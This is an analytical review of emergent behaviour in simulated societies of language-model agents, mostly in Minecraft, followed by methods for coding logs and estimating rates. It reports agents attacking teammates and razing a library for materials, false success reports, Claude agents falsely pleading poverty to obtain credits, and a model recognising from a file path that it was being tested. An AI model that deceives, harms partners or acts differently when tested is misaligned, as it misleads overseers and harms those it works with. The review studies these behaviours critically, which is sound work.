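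The GPT and Claude teams also organised themselves differently. 快科技 reports that the researchers compared the GPT teams, which split work into small jobs and exchanged messages constantly, to a swarm of bees. A Claude team was more like a group with a single leader, although it reached agreement more democratically. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), a summary of a ZDNet article, similarly describes democracies among the Claude agents and more formal messages. It also reports that the GPT agents tended to look for advantages outside normal play, while the Claude agents did not.

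The researchers think swarming produced steadier results because the real-time game rewards quick reactions. This is plausible, but a model that answered faster or had better knowledge of Mindustry would have an edge however its team was organised. They suggest mixing the models in different proportions and changing team sizes, which could help separate these explanations. Testing each model under both kinds of organisation would separate them more directly.

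GPT-6.1 Sol agents do not always swarm. In Civ50, the project's cooperative survival experiment, fifty of them followed a single leader. How a team organises itself may therefore depend on the game and the harness as much as on the model.

### Earlier observations in AgentVerse

Researchers were reporting both helpful and ruthless behaviour in Minecraft by 2023, when language models were far weaker. In *AgentVerse*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2023) described a general harness for groups of agents and tested it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. In each round, a recruiting agent describes the experts that the task needs, the experts discuss what to do, they carry out their decision, and an evaluator compares the result with the goal and gives feedback for the next round.

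In Minecraft, the agents had to work together to craft items such as paper, paintings, books and bookshelves. Chen and colleagues read the agents' discussions and sorted the behaviour into three types: volunteer, conformity and destructive. They give one or more examples of each type but no counts.

Volunteer behaviour means offering time, materials or help. In one example, Alice and Bob needed three sugar canes to make two sheets of paper. Alice offered to collect the canes while Bob waited, but Bob suggested they both collect them, which would be quicker. In another, Alice had the canes and Bob had the crafting table, so Alice offered to drop the canes for Bob to use. In a third, Alice and Bob had finished their own jobs and offered to help Charlie, who was still looking for leather.

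Bob's suggestion is a sensible response to a wasteful plan. The harness did not instruct him to volunteer, but he did so during a discussion stage meant to improve the group's plan, where "Bob waits" was an obvious thing to object to. The same offer would be stronger evidence of initiative if it came from an agent busy with its own work, outside any planning discussion.

Conformity means giving in to the group. All three agents were supposed to gather leather, but Charlie began crafting unrelated items. Alice and Bob criticised this in the next discussion, and Charlie admitted the mistake and went back to the task. Conformity helped in this case, but in the same paper's mathematics tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo agents that had started with the right answer sometimes abandoned it after a colleague gave them wrong feedback. Chen and colleagues trace roughly a tenth of the errors on one set of problems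 to this, and did not see it with GPT-4. Charlie's return to work may therefore reflect a general readiness to agree with criticism. One could test this by having Alice and Bob criticise an agent that was doing the right thing.

Some agents occasionally turned destructive, attacking other agents for raw materials instead of gathering them, or tearing down an entire village library. Both methods work in Minecraft, because dead players drop their belongings and broken bookshelves yield books. Chen and colleagues interpret these acts as attempts at efficiency and warn that similar shortcuts could be dangerous where people are involved. The interpretation is reasonable, but human players often dismantle village libraries, so an agent could also have picked up the practice from them. Attacking a partner in a cooperative task is harder to excuse as ordinary play.

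### Useful tactics, harmful shortcuts and unhelpful habits

One can sort these behaviours by asking whether they helped with the goal and who bore the cost.

| Behaviour | Effect | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the stronghold from two throws | Narrowed a search of more than a kilometre to a small area | Useful tactic |
| Recovering the twelve eyes | Saved hours of repeated work | Useful tactic |
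| Investigating the broken tool | Gave the GPT side other ways to proceed | Useful tactic |
| Attacking other agents for materials | Sped up the crafting at a partner's expense | Harmful shortcut |
| Tearing down the village library | Sped up the crafting and destroyed a building | Harmful shortcut |
| Deciding that blocks were unbreakable | Took some Claude agents out of the attack | Unhelpful habit |
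| Crafting items unrelated to the task | Delayed the group until the others objected | Unhelpful habit |
| Reporting a success that had not happened | Gave teammates false information | Unhelpful habit |

The word "habit" is provisional, because a habit has to recur and most of these entries rest on one or two described instances.

Some behaviour is hard to classify, such as the dragon hunters' leap into the void. It helped the team, but it took advantage of the way the game unloads an empty dimension. A strict judge might call it a harmless shortcut. The fifth agent, which was also watching for exploited flaws in the evaluation, did not flag it, and the objective allowed any means within the rules.

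Developers' own lists of emergent behaviour can favour useful behaviour. Faldor and colleagues list specialisation, shared memory, home-made tools, mutual help and corrections, but put the deaths and failed programs among the limitations, although those mistakes were also unprompted. Measuring how often an agent works out what its situation requires also means counting the times it did not, such as the nearly eight hours between the opening of the portal and auratian's message about the crystals.

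## Leaders, rules and customs in groups of agents

Observers can usually trace a rescue or a shortcut to a single agent, but a leader, a ration system or a religion exists only because several agents go along with it. Such things are emergent in the sense that they arise from interaction. Accounts of simulated societies often also present them as the agents' own inventions. Readers can judge that claim only if they know what the researchers put into the group beforehand, such as a job description, a constitution or a handful of believers.

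A seed is content that researchers give to one or more agents at the start, and it spreads when other agents take it up. If researchers tell one agent to hold a party and twelve others later know about it, the agents passed on the news but did not come up with the party. Showing that agents invented something requires a search of the prompts for anything like it, while showing that they spread it requires a count at the start, a count at the end and an estimate of how many agents would have come to it anyway. That last number can be large when all the agents run on the same model and tend to produce similar ideas. The same problem arises in a dispute about the naming game, in which agents settle on a shared name for something.

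### Fifty agents and a one-line goal

Civ50, an experiment that Y Combinator and Olam Labs published in October 2026, gave fifty GPT-6.1 Sol agents three hours in a survival world and one goal, "Build a thriving civilization." They could all look one another up in a directory, send private messages, and read and write files on a shared computer.

The agents spread out to explore and cut down almost every tree near the starting point within 90 seconds. Then night fell, and monsters killed agents all over the settlement. Rafe was mining coal when a zombie appeared and caught him as he fled. Vera killed a zombie and a skeleton while lighting up a quarry, then made fertiliser from the skeleton's bone and carried it to the farm, where a spider killed her. Twenty-two of the run's 34 deaths came in the first 20 minutes.

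The agents spent most of the remaining time in crowded shelters, sharing out scarce food. They ran the colony through what Y Combinator calls a pseudo-government, in which they recorded rations in a ledger, wrote down rules, issued permits and put individual agents in charge of specific jobs. They sent about 5,900 messages, an average of 118 per agent, or one every minute and a half.

### How Ada came to lead

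An agent called Ada led the settlement, though nobody had appointed it. Other agents wrote to Ada for approval, and Ada wrote a plan for the colony on the shared computer. In the plan, Ada gave the coordinates of the storage chests and the first six wheat plants, put named agents in charge of building, mining and food, and ranked renewable food and lighting ahead of other work. Ada also told agents to stop building storage the colony didn't need.

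Ada was the first name in the directory, and Y Combinator reports that the hierarchy followed the directory's order. This changes what the claim "a hierarchy emerged" can mean, because that order bears differently on at least two parts of it: that the group would have a leader, and that the leader would be Ada.

The order of the list probably determined which agent became leader. If all fifty agents had been equally likely to lead, Ada, the first on the list, would have had a 2% chance. The coincidence is less striking than a 2% chance would be, because observers would also have noticed a pattern if the leader had been the last on the list or the first to speak. Still, we need not assume that Ada planned better or was more persuasive than the others. A different order might have produced a different leader with the same powers.

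The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. Fifty copies of one model, choosing whom to consult from the same list, may lean slightly towards the top name. Ada, listed first, would then have received more reports than any other agent and become the sensible one to ask because it had the most information. In this account, the agents' messages turned a small bias from the list into a hierarchy. The order of the first few hundred messages could confirm or refute this. If agents were already asking Ada for approval before Ada had done anything, the list had influenced them. If they began only after the settlement plan appeared, Ada had at least partly earned the position.

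The agents deserve more credit for having a leader at all, since no instruction mentioned one. But the setup made a leader useful. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, far too many for everyone to keep in touch by private message, while a single coordinator needs only 49 connections.

One test is to shuffle the directory before each of ten or twenty runs. If the agent listed first keeps becoming leader, order explains it. If Ada leads wherever she is listed, the name itself may be the cause, perhaps because a model trained on a lot of writing about computing associates it with the pioneer Ada Lovelace. Another test is to give every agent the list in a different order. The agents would then have no shared first name to converge on, and any leader who still emerged would do so because of something that happened during the run.

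### Rations, permits and the fertiliser post

By the end of the first hour, food was so short that an agent called Ines was approving requests for single fish. At 63 minutes and 44 seconds, Ines allowed Lorcan, whose hunger bar was at 3 out of 20, to take one cooked cod from a particular chest, and told Lorcan to eat it, confirm the effect and avoid mining afterwards. Ines also kept a file of the neediest agents. At one point Orla was first in the queue, with 1.4 of 20 health points and about 180 blocks from the kitchen.

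Some of these detailed rules had a practical purpose. Ada told the agents to reserve food in a named chest and never to toss it to someone in a crowd, because a dropped item in Minecraft goes to whichever player touches it first. Ada also asked for proof that the recipient had received and eaten the food before Ines marked the request as served. This was a reasonable precaution because language-model agents can say they will do something and then not do it. *Project Sid* (2024), an earlier study of agent societies by the start-up Altera, describes how an agent can agree in chat to hand over a pickaxe while the part of its harness that chooses actions sends it exploring instead.

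Four agents spent 11 minutes deciding which one of them alone could put fertiliser on a single wheat plot. According to 林 (2026), in *研究揭AI代理群Minecraft困境*, a Taiwanese news report, the researchers compared this to groups of coding agents, which can also refine their division of labour until the work stalls. They call this a coordination trap. Tyson (2026), in *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, attributed the colony's failure to "paralyzing bureaucracy".

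The order of events makes that diagnosis doubtful. The agents had lost their nearby trees after 90 seconds and had suffered most of their deaths by the twentieth minute, while the surviving examples of rationing come from later. Scarcity may have produced the bureaucracy, and a colony with fifty agents and six wheat plants would have struggled however it was governed. The fertiliser discussion took up at most 44 of the run's 9,000 agent-minutes, or about 0.5%. Many similar discussions could have added up to a serious loss of time, but checking this would require counting the hours that agents spent talking when they could have been producing food. Another useful test would be to start the same group beside a well-stocked farm. If the permits and ledgers still appeared, scarcity could not be the reason for them.

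The one-line goal of building a civilisation may also have suggested some of this behaviour. Altera's researchers define a civilisation as a society with specialised roles, organised governance, and progress in fields such as science, art and commerce. Most people would define it similarly, as would a model trained on their writing, so an agent that appoints officials after being told to build a civilisation is arguably following instructions. No prompt asked for a ration ledger or a fertiliser operator, so the agents came up with those themselves, but it is less clear that they turned to government unprompted. Telling another fifty agents only to keep everyone fed would show how much the word "civilisation" influenced the result.

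### Caution after the first night

After the first night the agents dropped many of their ambitious projects, and on later nights they huddled in shelters. After the third night, Ada told them to stop optional digging, building and distant scouting, and to "Idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks." Y Combinator points out that an agent that died lost only the gear it was carrying.

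Deaths fell from about one a minute in the first 20 minutes to one every 13 minutes in the rest of the run. Over the whole run, the colony had one death for every 4.4 hours that an agent played. The dragon hunters, who had as little to lose, each died about once every 11 minutes. The two groups ran on different models, but their goals also differed. Agents have to leave shelter to kill a dragon, whereas the colony's agents may well have thought that a "thriving" civilisation was one whose members stay alive.

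The consequences of death also varied between agents. Ada's food plan lists one agent, Jessa, as having a verified fishing rod, and the settlement plan lists one agent with a hoe. If Jessa had died far from help, the colony could have lost a source of food. But under Minecraft's usual rules a dead player comes back with full health and a full hunger bar, so a starving agent with no possessions would have gained by dying. The dragon hunters used death deliberately when they jumped into the void together. Nothing in the published Civ50 files suggests that the agents there considered doing the same.

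Ada gave hunger as the reason for the order. The memo begins with a "hungry workforce", and running, jumping and mining all use up food in Minecraft, so resting indoors is a sensible way to make it last, even without any fear of zombies. The harness may also have encouraged caution, because each death added a short line to a file called death_log.md on the agents' computer, and an agent that reads the file is reminded of every past death. This would be easy to test by running the agents without the file.

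A single agent can retreat after a loss. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes an agent that got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour test but took to farming after a Creeper, an exploding monster, blew it up. In a group, one agent's loss can also make others cautious. There were 34 deaths among fifty agents, so at least sixteen agents never died, but Ada's order told them to stay in too. Their caution came from other agents' losses and spread through a shared file, without any researcher seeding it.

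All of this comes from one run. Y Combinator has since started a colony of 25 agents on another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Because both the model and the group size differ, the new colony cannot show how often 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents would end up rationing cod.

### A Valentine's party

The best-known idea that researchers have planted in a group of agents is a party invitation, reported in *Generative Agents* (2023) by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. The paper describes 25 agents, run on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, in Smallville, a village in a simple two-dimensional game. Each agent had a one-paragraph biography. The harness stored each agent's observations, retrieved those that seemed relevant and occasionally had the model draw broader conclusions from them.

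Park and colleagues gave one agent, the café owner Isabella Rodriguez, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam Moore, the intention of running for mayor. At the start, only Isabella knew about the party and only Sam knew about his candidacy. When the researchers interviewed all 25 agents after two simulated days, thirteen knew about the party and eight knew about the candidacy. The researchers then searched the memories of those who knew for the conversations in which they had heard the news, and found that no agent had made it up.

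This check makes the spread unusually well documented. An agent might come up with a Valentine's party by itself, but it is very unlikely to guess the café and the hour. The agents also added details. Isabella invited customers and decorated the café with help from her friend Maria, who asked Klaus to come along. But the prompts supplied some of this material. Maria's biography mentioned a crush on Klaus, and in the code that the researchers released, Isabella's starting description has her telling everyone to come, so the first round of invitations was prompted as well as the party.

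Isabella invited twelve agents, and five turned up. Three of the absentees had other commitments; one was a painter preparing for a show. The other four said in interviews that they were interested but had made no plan to go. Passing on news is easy for a language model, which only has to mention it in conversation, but acting on the news meant remembering it at the right time and arranging the day around it.

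### Jobs, taxes and a religion in Minecraft

*Project Sid* ran groups of 10 to more than 1,000 GPT-4o agents in Minecraft. Its harness, called PIANO, runs ten modules at the same time, including modules for memory, goals, speech and social awareness. A central module makes the main decisions from a limited selection of information and passes those decisions to the modules that talk and act. The developers choose what goes into that selection, and they note that they can make agents highly sociable by always including social information. A talkative society may therefore partly reflect how they set up the harness.

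Altera's small experiments show what the social module does. In one, a chef with limited food met four hungry characters who felt differently about the chef. Over six repeats, the chef gave more to the characters it believed valued it most. In another, an agent had to follow the changing moods of three characters in conversation. It managed this in four repeats, but could not once the researchers removed the module. These are proper ablations with repeated runs, though they measure simpler behaviour than that of a civilisation.

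The larger experiments looked at jobs, rules and culture. In the jobs experiment, thirty agents shared a single mission, to build an efficient village. A language model then inferred each agent's role from the goals that agent had set itself. The agents settled into jobs such as farmer, guard and engineer, and they acted accordingly. Farmers collected seeds, for example, and guards made fences. They specialised less clearly without the social module. This experiment left more to the agents than the other two, because the researchers did not assign the jobs. However, the jobs are standard for a village in a game, and the role labels depend on the language model's interpretation of the agents' stated goals.

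In the rules experiment, twenty-five agents started under a constitution that required them to put a fifth of their possessions into a community chest at set times. The researchers added agents who campaigned for or against taxes, and an election manager who turned opinions into amendments for a vote. Where the campaigners opposed taxes, the agents voted for a lower rate and then paid less. The researchers had supplied the tax, the voting and the debate about the rate. The experiment was built to measure whether agents would change their behaviour in line with a rule they had changed themselves, and they did.

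Altera placed twenty priests in one town of a world with 500 agents. The priests preached Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and had instructions to convert others. Over the next two hours, the religion's vocabulary spread to other towns. The researchers counted an agent as a convert if it used words such as "Pastafarian", and as an indirect convert if it only mentioned pasta or spaghetti. This method probably overstates belief, because it would count an agent that used the word "Pastafarian" while refusing to convert. Converts who kept preaching after the priests had moved away would be better evidence that the religion had taken hold.

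News outlets tended to leave out what the researchers had set up in advance. Tom's Hardware's *AI created a Minecraft AI village with up to 1,000 inhabitants* lists the spread of Pastafarianism next to the agents' choice of jobs, as if the two were alike. OODA Loop's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own* opens by describing the agents as "left to their own devices", but later mentions "a nudge through text prompting". That nudge was a shared mission for the jobs and twenty missionaries for the religion.

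Altera also tried a hierarchy. *What is Project Sid?* describes a scenario in which a queen gave managers a task, such as making an iron pickaxe, and they passed it on to workers. Unlike in Ada's case, the researchers had supplied every rank, so the experiment could only show whether orders reached the workers intact. One agent's failure to communicate often led the others further and further from the original goal. Ada's colony had the same weakness, since so much of its planning depended on one agent's files.

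### Five towns with the same constitution

Some researchers give their agents far more at the start than Civ50's one-line goal. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, and live real-world weather and news. Ten agents live there for 15 days. Each has a profession, a personality and a long-term aim. They need energy to survive and credits to recharge it. They can propose laws at the town hall, and a law passes if 70% of the agents support it.

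The researchers set up five copies of the town that differed only in the model behind the agents. Four used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture. The crime rate below is the share of an agent population's actions that were punches, thefts or arson. The last column counts false statements that the researchers confirmed against the town's records.

| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Crime rate | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed false statements |
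|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 15 | 12 |

The Grok agents were all dead within four days. Fortune (2026) reports 683 crimes in the Gemini town and two in the GPT-5-mini town, which lasted only seven days. The GPT-5-mini agents had a ready-made parliament and put forward proposals, but they never voted on any.

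The towns had identical roles, rules and tools, so these cannot by themselves explain why the towns turned out so differently. Either the model or chance must have made a difference. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same broad outcome for that town each time, but they do not give the number of runs and publish figures from only one run per town. The models were cheaper versions that newer ones have since overtaken, so the ranking is out of date. The design is still valuable because it holds the roles, rules and tools constant.

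The published prompts contain many of the ideas that the agents went on to act out, so holding the prompts constant does not make the results unprompted. On the first day in the Claude town, an agent called Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" on agents that did too little, and it passed. Flora's role was to push for taxes, penalties and an economy that punishes inaction. Kade's role involved public wagers, and the town's new articles included one on accountability for wagers. In the mixed town, Lovely, whose role was to preserve shared history and create rituals, built a brick monument to dead agents. In each case the general idea came from the prompt, and the agents added the particular form and, for Flora's tax, the votes to make it law.

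The prompt also encouraged violence, so it would be wrong to call the punches unprompted. Agents need "influence", and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, then adds that physical violence is criminal. In the Grok town, the first recorded punch came from Blackbox, whose role includes taking what it can. This mixed message is a fair test of which half a model will follow, and the Claude and Gemini agents clearly responded to it differently. The PIMMUR audit of published agent societies checks for hints like those in this prompt.

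Voting in the Claude town is a better candidate for unprompted behaviour, because it went against the agents' prompt. They were told to weigh proposals critically and not to vote for everything, but 98% of their 332 votes were in favour. The voting procedure may explain part of this. The proposer counted as a supporter, so a proposal passed once six others had backed it, and the 58 proposals received an average of 5.7 votes each. If voting closed at that point, agents who might have objected later could not vote. However, the Gemini agents were more divided under the same procedure.

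False statements are another candidate for unprompted behaviour. The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they had the most confirmed deceptive statements, with 18. Typically an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone gave it one, while the records showed that it still had credits. Pretending to be poor was not part of any agent's role, but the agents had a motive, because they were told in the prompt that they would die if their energy ran out. The count of 18 exaggerates how often this happened, since a plea to five agents counts as five statements. The researchers estimate that all 29 statements flagged in the Claude agents' town, including some made as part of declared experiments, came from about six episodes.

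### Whether agents adopt their neighbours' customs

The mixed town offers the most direct evidence on how behaviour spreads between agents, because models with different habits lived there together. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, and 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of more peaceful neighbours, and call such changes normative drift.

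Casting may be a simpler explanation for some of the drop. In the mixed town, Grok controlled only three agents: a scientist, an engineer and the spy Blackbox. In its own town it also played Flora, whose role mentions destabilising rivals, and Anchor, whose role recommends physical confrontations, but Gemini played both in the mixed town. Comparing the same three characters in both towns would remove this difference. The model clearly matters too, since Kade's crime rate was 3.6% when Grok played the part and 0.07% when Claude played it in the mixed town.

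Kade is also the main example of drift in the other direction. It committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, after Flora had burned down its home twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole credits from it twice. Kade may have picked up local customs, or it may always have been disposed to retaliate and had no reason to in the Claude town, where nobody had burned its home. One could test this by placing Kade in a violent town where nobody attacks it. It should start stealing there if it has absorbed the local norms, but not if it only retaliates.

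The mixed town's three surviving agents also developed a custom of preparing for a new resident. They passed a proposal to create an agent called Lux, then spent several days preparing, passed a welcome protocol and published a letter to the newcomer, but Lux never appeared. The town's rules allowed them to propose new agents, and Lovely's role encouraged ceremony. However, no prompt mentioned Lux, and no other town attempted anything similar, perhaps because the others had lost either nobody or everyone.

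The table sets out what each study supplied and what its agents added.

| Study | Supplied by the researchers | Added by the agents | Independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative Agents* | Biographies; one agent's plan for a party, with its time and place | Word of mouth, decorations, attendance by five of twelve guests | One |
| *Project Sid* | A village mission; a tax law, campaigners and a vote; twenty priests | Choice of jobs; a changed tax rate and payments to match; spread of the religion's vocabulary | Six for the chef and four for the changing moods; one 500-agent world for the religion |
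| Civ50 | A one-line goal; an ordered directory, private messages and a shared computer | Ada's authority, the ration ledger, permits, the fertiliser post, the retreat indoors | One |
| *Emergence World* | Roles with aims, a constitution, a town hall, tools for crime and warnings against using them | New laws, false pleas of poverty, retaliation, preparations for Lux | Several per town, number not given; figures from one each |

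## How behaviours are detected, recorded and compared with chance

Civ50's ration ledger and the dragon hunters' dirt pillars each come from a single run, and Chen and Gao did not count the blueprints that contained scaffolding. Reports like these can show that a behaviour occurred, but not how often it occurs. To measure that, researchers need full records of several runs, a clear rule for recognising the behaviour, and an estimate of how often it would occur by chance.

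### What the records contain

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as any record that an AI system produces as it runs. Logs include the prompts a model receives, its replies, the results of its actions, and details such as times and error codes. The guide mainly covers tests of capability and safety, but agents in games produce similar records.

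| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Which blocks the agent placed or removed, and in what order | Why it did so, and often whether the model or the control library chose the action |
| Generated code | What the model tried to do, sometimes with comments on the purpose | Whether the program worked as intended |
| Messages | What one agent told another, and when | Whether the message was true |
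| Stated reasoning | A reason that the model wrote down | Whether that reason led to the action |
| Video | What the behaviour looked like | The commands behind it and anything off camera |

These records are most useful together. For example, researchers can check the generated code to see whether the model planned a pillar seen in a video, and use a log of deaths to identify false messages, such as janesick's claim to have brought back the blaze powder.

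Mismatches between a model's stated reasoning and its later actions are hard to find automatically. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a language-model scanner that compares a model's reasoning with its final answer. The scanner missed many of the mismatches in a test set, especially the subtler ones.

A log should also include what the agent received. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a safety test whose error messages contained a file path that included the word "benchmark". The model could tell from the path that it was taking a test, and researchers discovered this only later. A log of only the agent's actions would not have contained these messages.

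Complete logs are often too long for a person to read. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, note that some tests use between 100 million and a billion tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) per task. Researchers therefore search logs with scanners, which may be ordinary programs or language models. The simplest scanners look for keywords. Dubois and colleagues searched logs of cybersecurity tasks for refusals, using words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". They found a few refusals but missed others that used different words. A search for "scaffold" in a Minecraft log would miss an agent that wrote about stacking dirt, and it would also miss the route planner's list of scaffolding materials, which is spelled "scafoldingBlocks", with one f.

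*Transect* (2026) describes a newer tool that uses both kinds of scanner. Programs extract recorded events from a long run, while language models classify what the agent was doing at each stage. The summary links to the original log, so readers can check each claim.

### Finding scaffolding in a block log

MineCEraft, the construction benchmark, shows what a useful action log looks like. Its harness records the agent's actions in detail, and Lee and colleagues use a program to recover the order in which the agent placed and removed blocks. The program represents a building as a set of blocks, each with three coordinates and a material. Lee and colleagues use these records to grade buildings, not to look for scaffolding. But if each entry also included the agent's position, a program could count a block as scaffolding when it meets four conditions:

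1. The agent placed the block.
2. The block is not part of the target building, which has either nothing or a different material in that position.
3. The agent later stood on the block, or on a column resting on it, to place part of the building that was otherwise out of reach.
4. The agent then removed the block.

Suppose an agent on foot is building a stone wall ten blocks high. The top layer rests on a surface nine blocks up, but from the ground the agent can only build on surfaces up to about six blocks high. It therefore stacks four dirt blocks next to the wall, climbs them, places the last stones and digs the dirt away. All four dirt blocks meet the conditions. If the agent had left them standing, they would still have worked as scaffolding, but one could argue that they were meant to stay.

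The third condition matters most because an agent can meet the other three by dropping a dirt block in the wrong place and correcting the mistake, or by placing a temporary block only to attach a stone to it. To apply the third condition properly, a program has to work out where else the agent could have stood, including on the unfinished wall or a nearby hill. In a team, the program should also allow for one agent building a pillar that another uses.

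The second condition requires a known target, which MineCEraft often lacks. Many different buildings would satisfy an instruction such as "build the frame of a two-story building using concrete". Material can serve as a rough substitute, since dirt in a concrete frame probably isn't part of the design. The MINDcraft construction tasks by White and colleagues are easier to search because their blueprints give coordinates.

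Even a precise rule can misclassify behaviour. MineCEraft's test of building order, for example, checks whether the required materials appear in the right sequence somewhere in the log. An agent would pass if it built most of the roof first, then the foundation, columns, walls and one last roof block. Researchers can catch such problems by trying a rule on made-up logs whose correct classification they already know.

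### Coding by people and by language models

Coordinates don't help much in detecting behaviour such as volunteering or caution, so someone has to read the messages and assign each episode to a category, which social scientists call coding. The coders should work from a written definition that the researchers fixed before looking at the runs they will count. Otherwise the definition tends to expand to fit whatever they find.

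*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a study of language models that cheated at chess. The study's definition of cheating included unexpected moves, because the agent might have been trying to confuse its opponent, so a model that simply played badly could be counted as cheating.

Coders should also be blind to which model or prompt produced a transcript, because a coder who expects Claude agents to be democratic may notice more votes in their logs. At least two people should code the same sample independently, so that the researchers can measure how well the coders agree.

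The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than luck would produce. Suppose two coders each find scaffolding in five runs out of 100, but only one of those runs is the same. They agree on 92 runs, which sounds impressive. Coders who picked five runs each at random would agree on about 90.5, however, so kappa is only 0.16.

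Language models now do much of the detection, with mixed results. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports on games in which an impostor tries to deceive the other players. Coders searched 48 logs for 23 kinds of deceptive act. Agreement (kappa) was 0.79 between two people and nearly as high, at 0.71, between people and a language model. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), agreement between a model and a person was much lower, at 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The model found reasoning in 18 of 56 steps, and the person found it in eight.

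The comparison with a person covered only 56 steps, and the two studies used different models as coders. But the definitions may also explain part of the gap, since reasoning is harder to define than a false alibi. That difficulty matters for research on unprompted behaviour, where the main dispute is often whether the agent reasoned.

Language models are also less reliable coders when the evidence is spread over a long log. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people judged each of 200 cases of coding agents at work. Language models agreed well with them on whether an agent had read forbidden files or damaged its environment, but did worse on whether it had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action from start to finish. Scaffolding is similarly hard to code because hundreds of other actions may separate a block's placement from its removal, so a program that reads coordinates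 is better suited to detecting it than a language model.

### How often automated coders are wrong

Mohl and colleagues show how to check a model coder before relying on it. They built model scanners to find flaws in tests of AI agents, such as broken tools or answers that the agent could look up. They wrote a scoring guide for each flaw, developed the scanners on one set of transcripts and tested them on 742 others. Clear examples were rare, so they also planted flaws in some tasks, which they used for development but not for the final test. The scanners found real flaws in five widely used tests, including some that reading transcripts at random would probably have missed. They also missed some flaws, and their accuracy varied with the test, the flaw and the model.

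The people who checked the final results could see what the scanners had found. This probably helped them notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, but it also means their judgments were not blind, so the agreement between people and scanners may be too high.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) reports separate error rates for false alarms and misses. The researchers used a language model to find posts in which agents disclosed information about their owners. People then checked 600 flagged posts and found that 12.0% of those flagged with high confidence were false alarms, as were 41.1% of those flagged with medium confidence. The researchers used only the high-confidence posts in their main analysis, which they also repeated in 1,000 simulations that allowed for the errors.

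Among 361 posts that the model had not flagged, people found six disclosures, or 1.7%. The share of all disclosures that the model missed can be much higher, especially when the behaviour is rare. For example, if the model flags 200 of 10,000 posts and 1.7% of the other 9,800 contain disclosures, it has missed about 167, almost as many as the 200 it flagged.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that researchers should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct their results, and not just report it alongside them. If a scanner flags a share q of all runs, catches a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the true rate is

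r = (q − f) / (s − f).

For example, if a scanner flags 6% of runs, catches half of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the runs without the behaviour, the true rate is about 8.3%.

### Accidents and rare tendencies

A behaviour that seems due to chance may be an accident that looked purposeful. For example, a mistake in the coordinates might leave a column of dirt next to a tower. Or the agent may have a real tendency to build such columns as scaffolding, but rarely do so. More runs will show how often the columns appear, but accidents can recur too. To rule out an accident, researchers have to check whether the columns appear more often when the agent needs them.

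Rare tendencies are easy to encounter if someone watches enough runs. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent shows a behaviour in 2% of runs, a developer who watches fifty independent runs has about a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. A screenshot of a run where it appears does not show whether the behaviour is rare or happens every time.

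A behaviour that appears in no run may still occur at a low rate. If n runs contain no example, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the true rate and (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability of seeing no example in n runs. If fifty runs without scaffolding contain no example, the rate could still be as high as about 6%. If researchers do only one run and it contains the behaviour, the same reasoning rules out only rates below 5%.

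These figures assume that coders never miss an example. If a coder catches only a share s of them, the bound rises to about 3/(sn). Mohl and colleagues allow for missed cases when they estimate how many transcripts must be checked, with no example found, to rule out a rate of 5% or more. Their estimate is about 75 for people who catch 80% of cases and about 120 for scanners that catch half.

The chance of finding something to report also rises if observers are looking for any interesting behaviour rather than a specific one. Suppose there are 100 kinds of behaviour that a developer would find worth reporting, each with a 2% chance of appearing in a given run. If they occur independently, a single run has an 87% chance of containing at least one, though the behaviours that appear will usually differ from run to run.

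The remedy is to find a behaviour in one set of runs and count it in another. Dubois and colleagues similarly recommend reading some logs by hand to form ideas, but warn that exploration alone cannot provide rigorous evidence. Fifty repeats of the dragon run would cost about $26,000 in model calls at list prices.

### Why fifty agents in one world are one run

The fifty agents in Civ50 are not fifty independent observations, because they shared a map, a food supply, a set of files and, before long, a leader. Ada's single decision to tell everyone to stay indoors made dozens of agents cautious. The 2,783 programs in the dragon run are not independent trials either, because the agents reused one another's code.

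Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They estimate the effective number of observations with the formula

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ measures how much more alike members of the same group are than members of different groups. Even with ρ at only 0.1, fifty agents provide as much information as eight or nine independent ones. If ρ is 1, they provide as much as one. That is the right figure for a question such as whether a leader emerges, because a colony can answer it only once.

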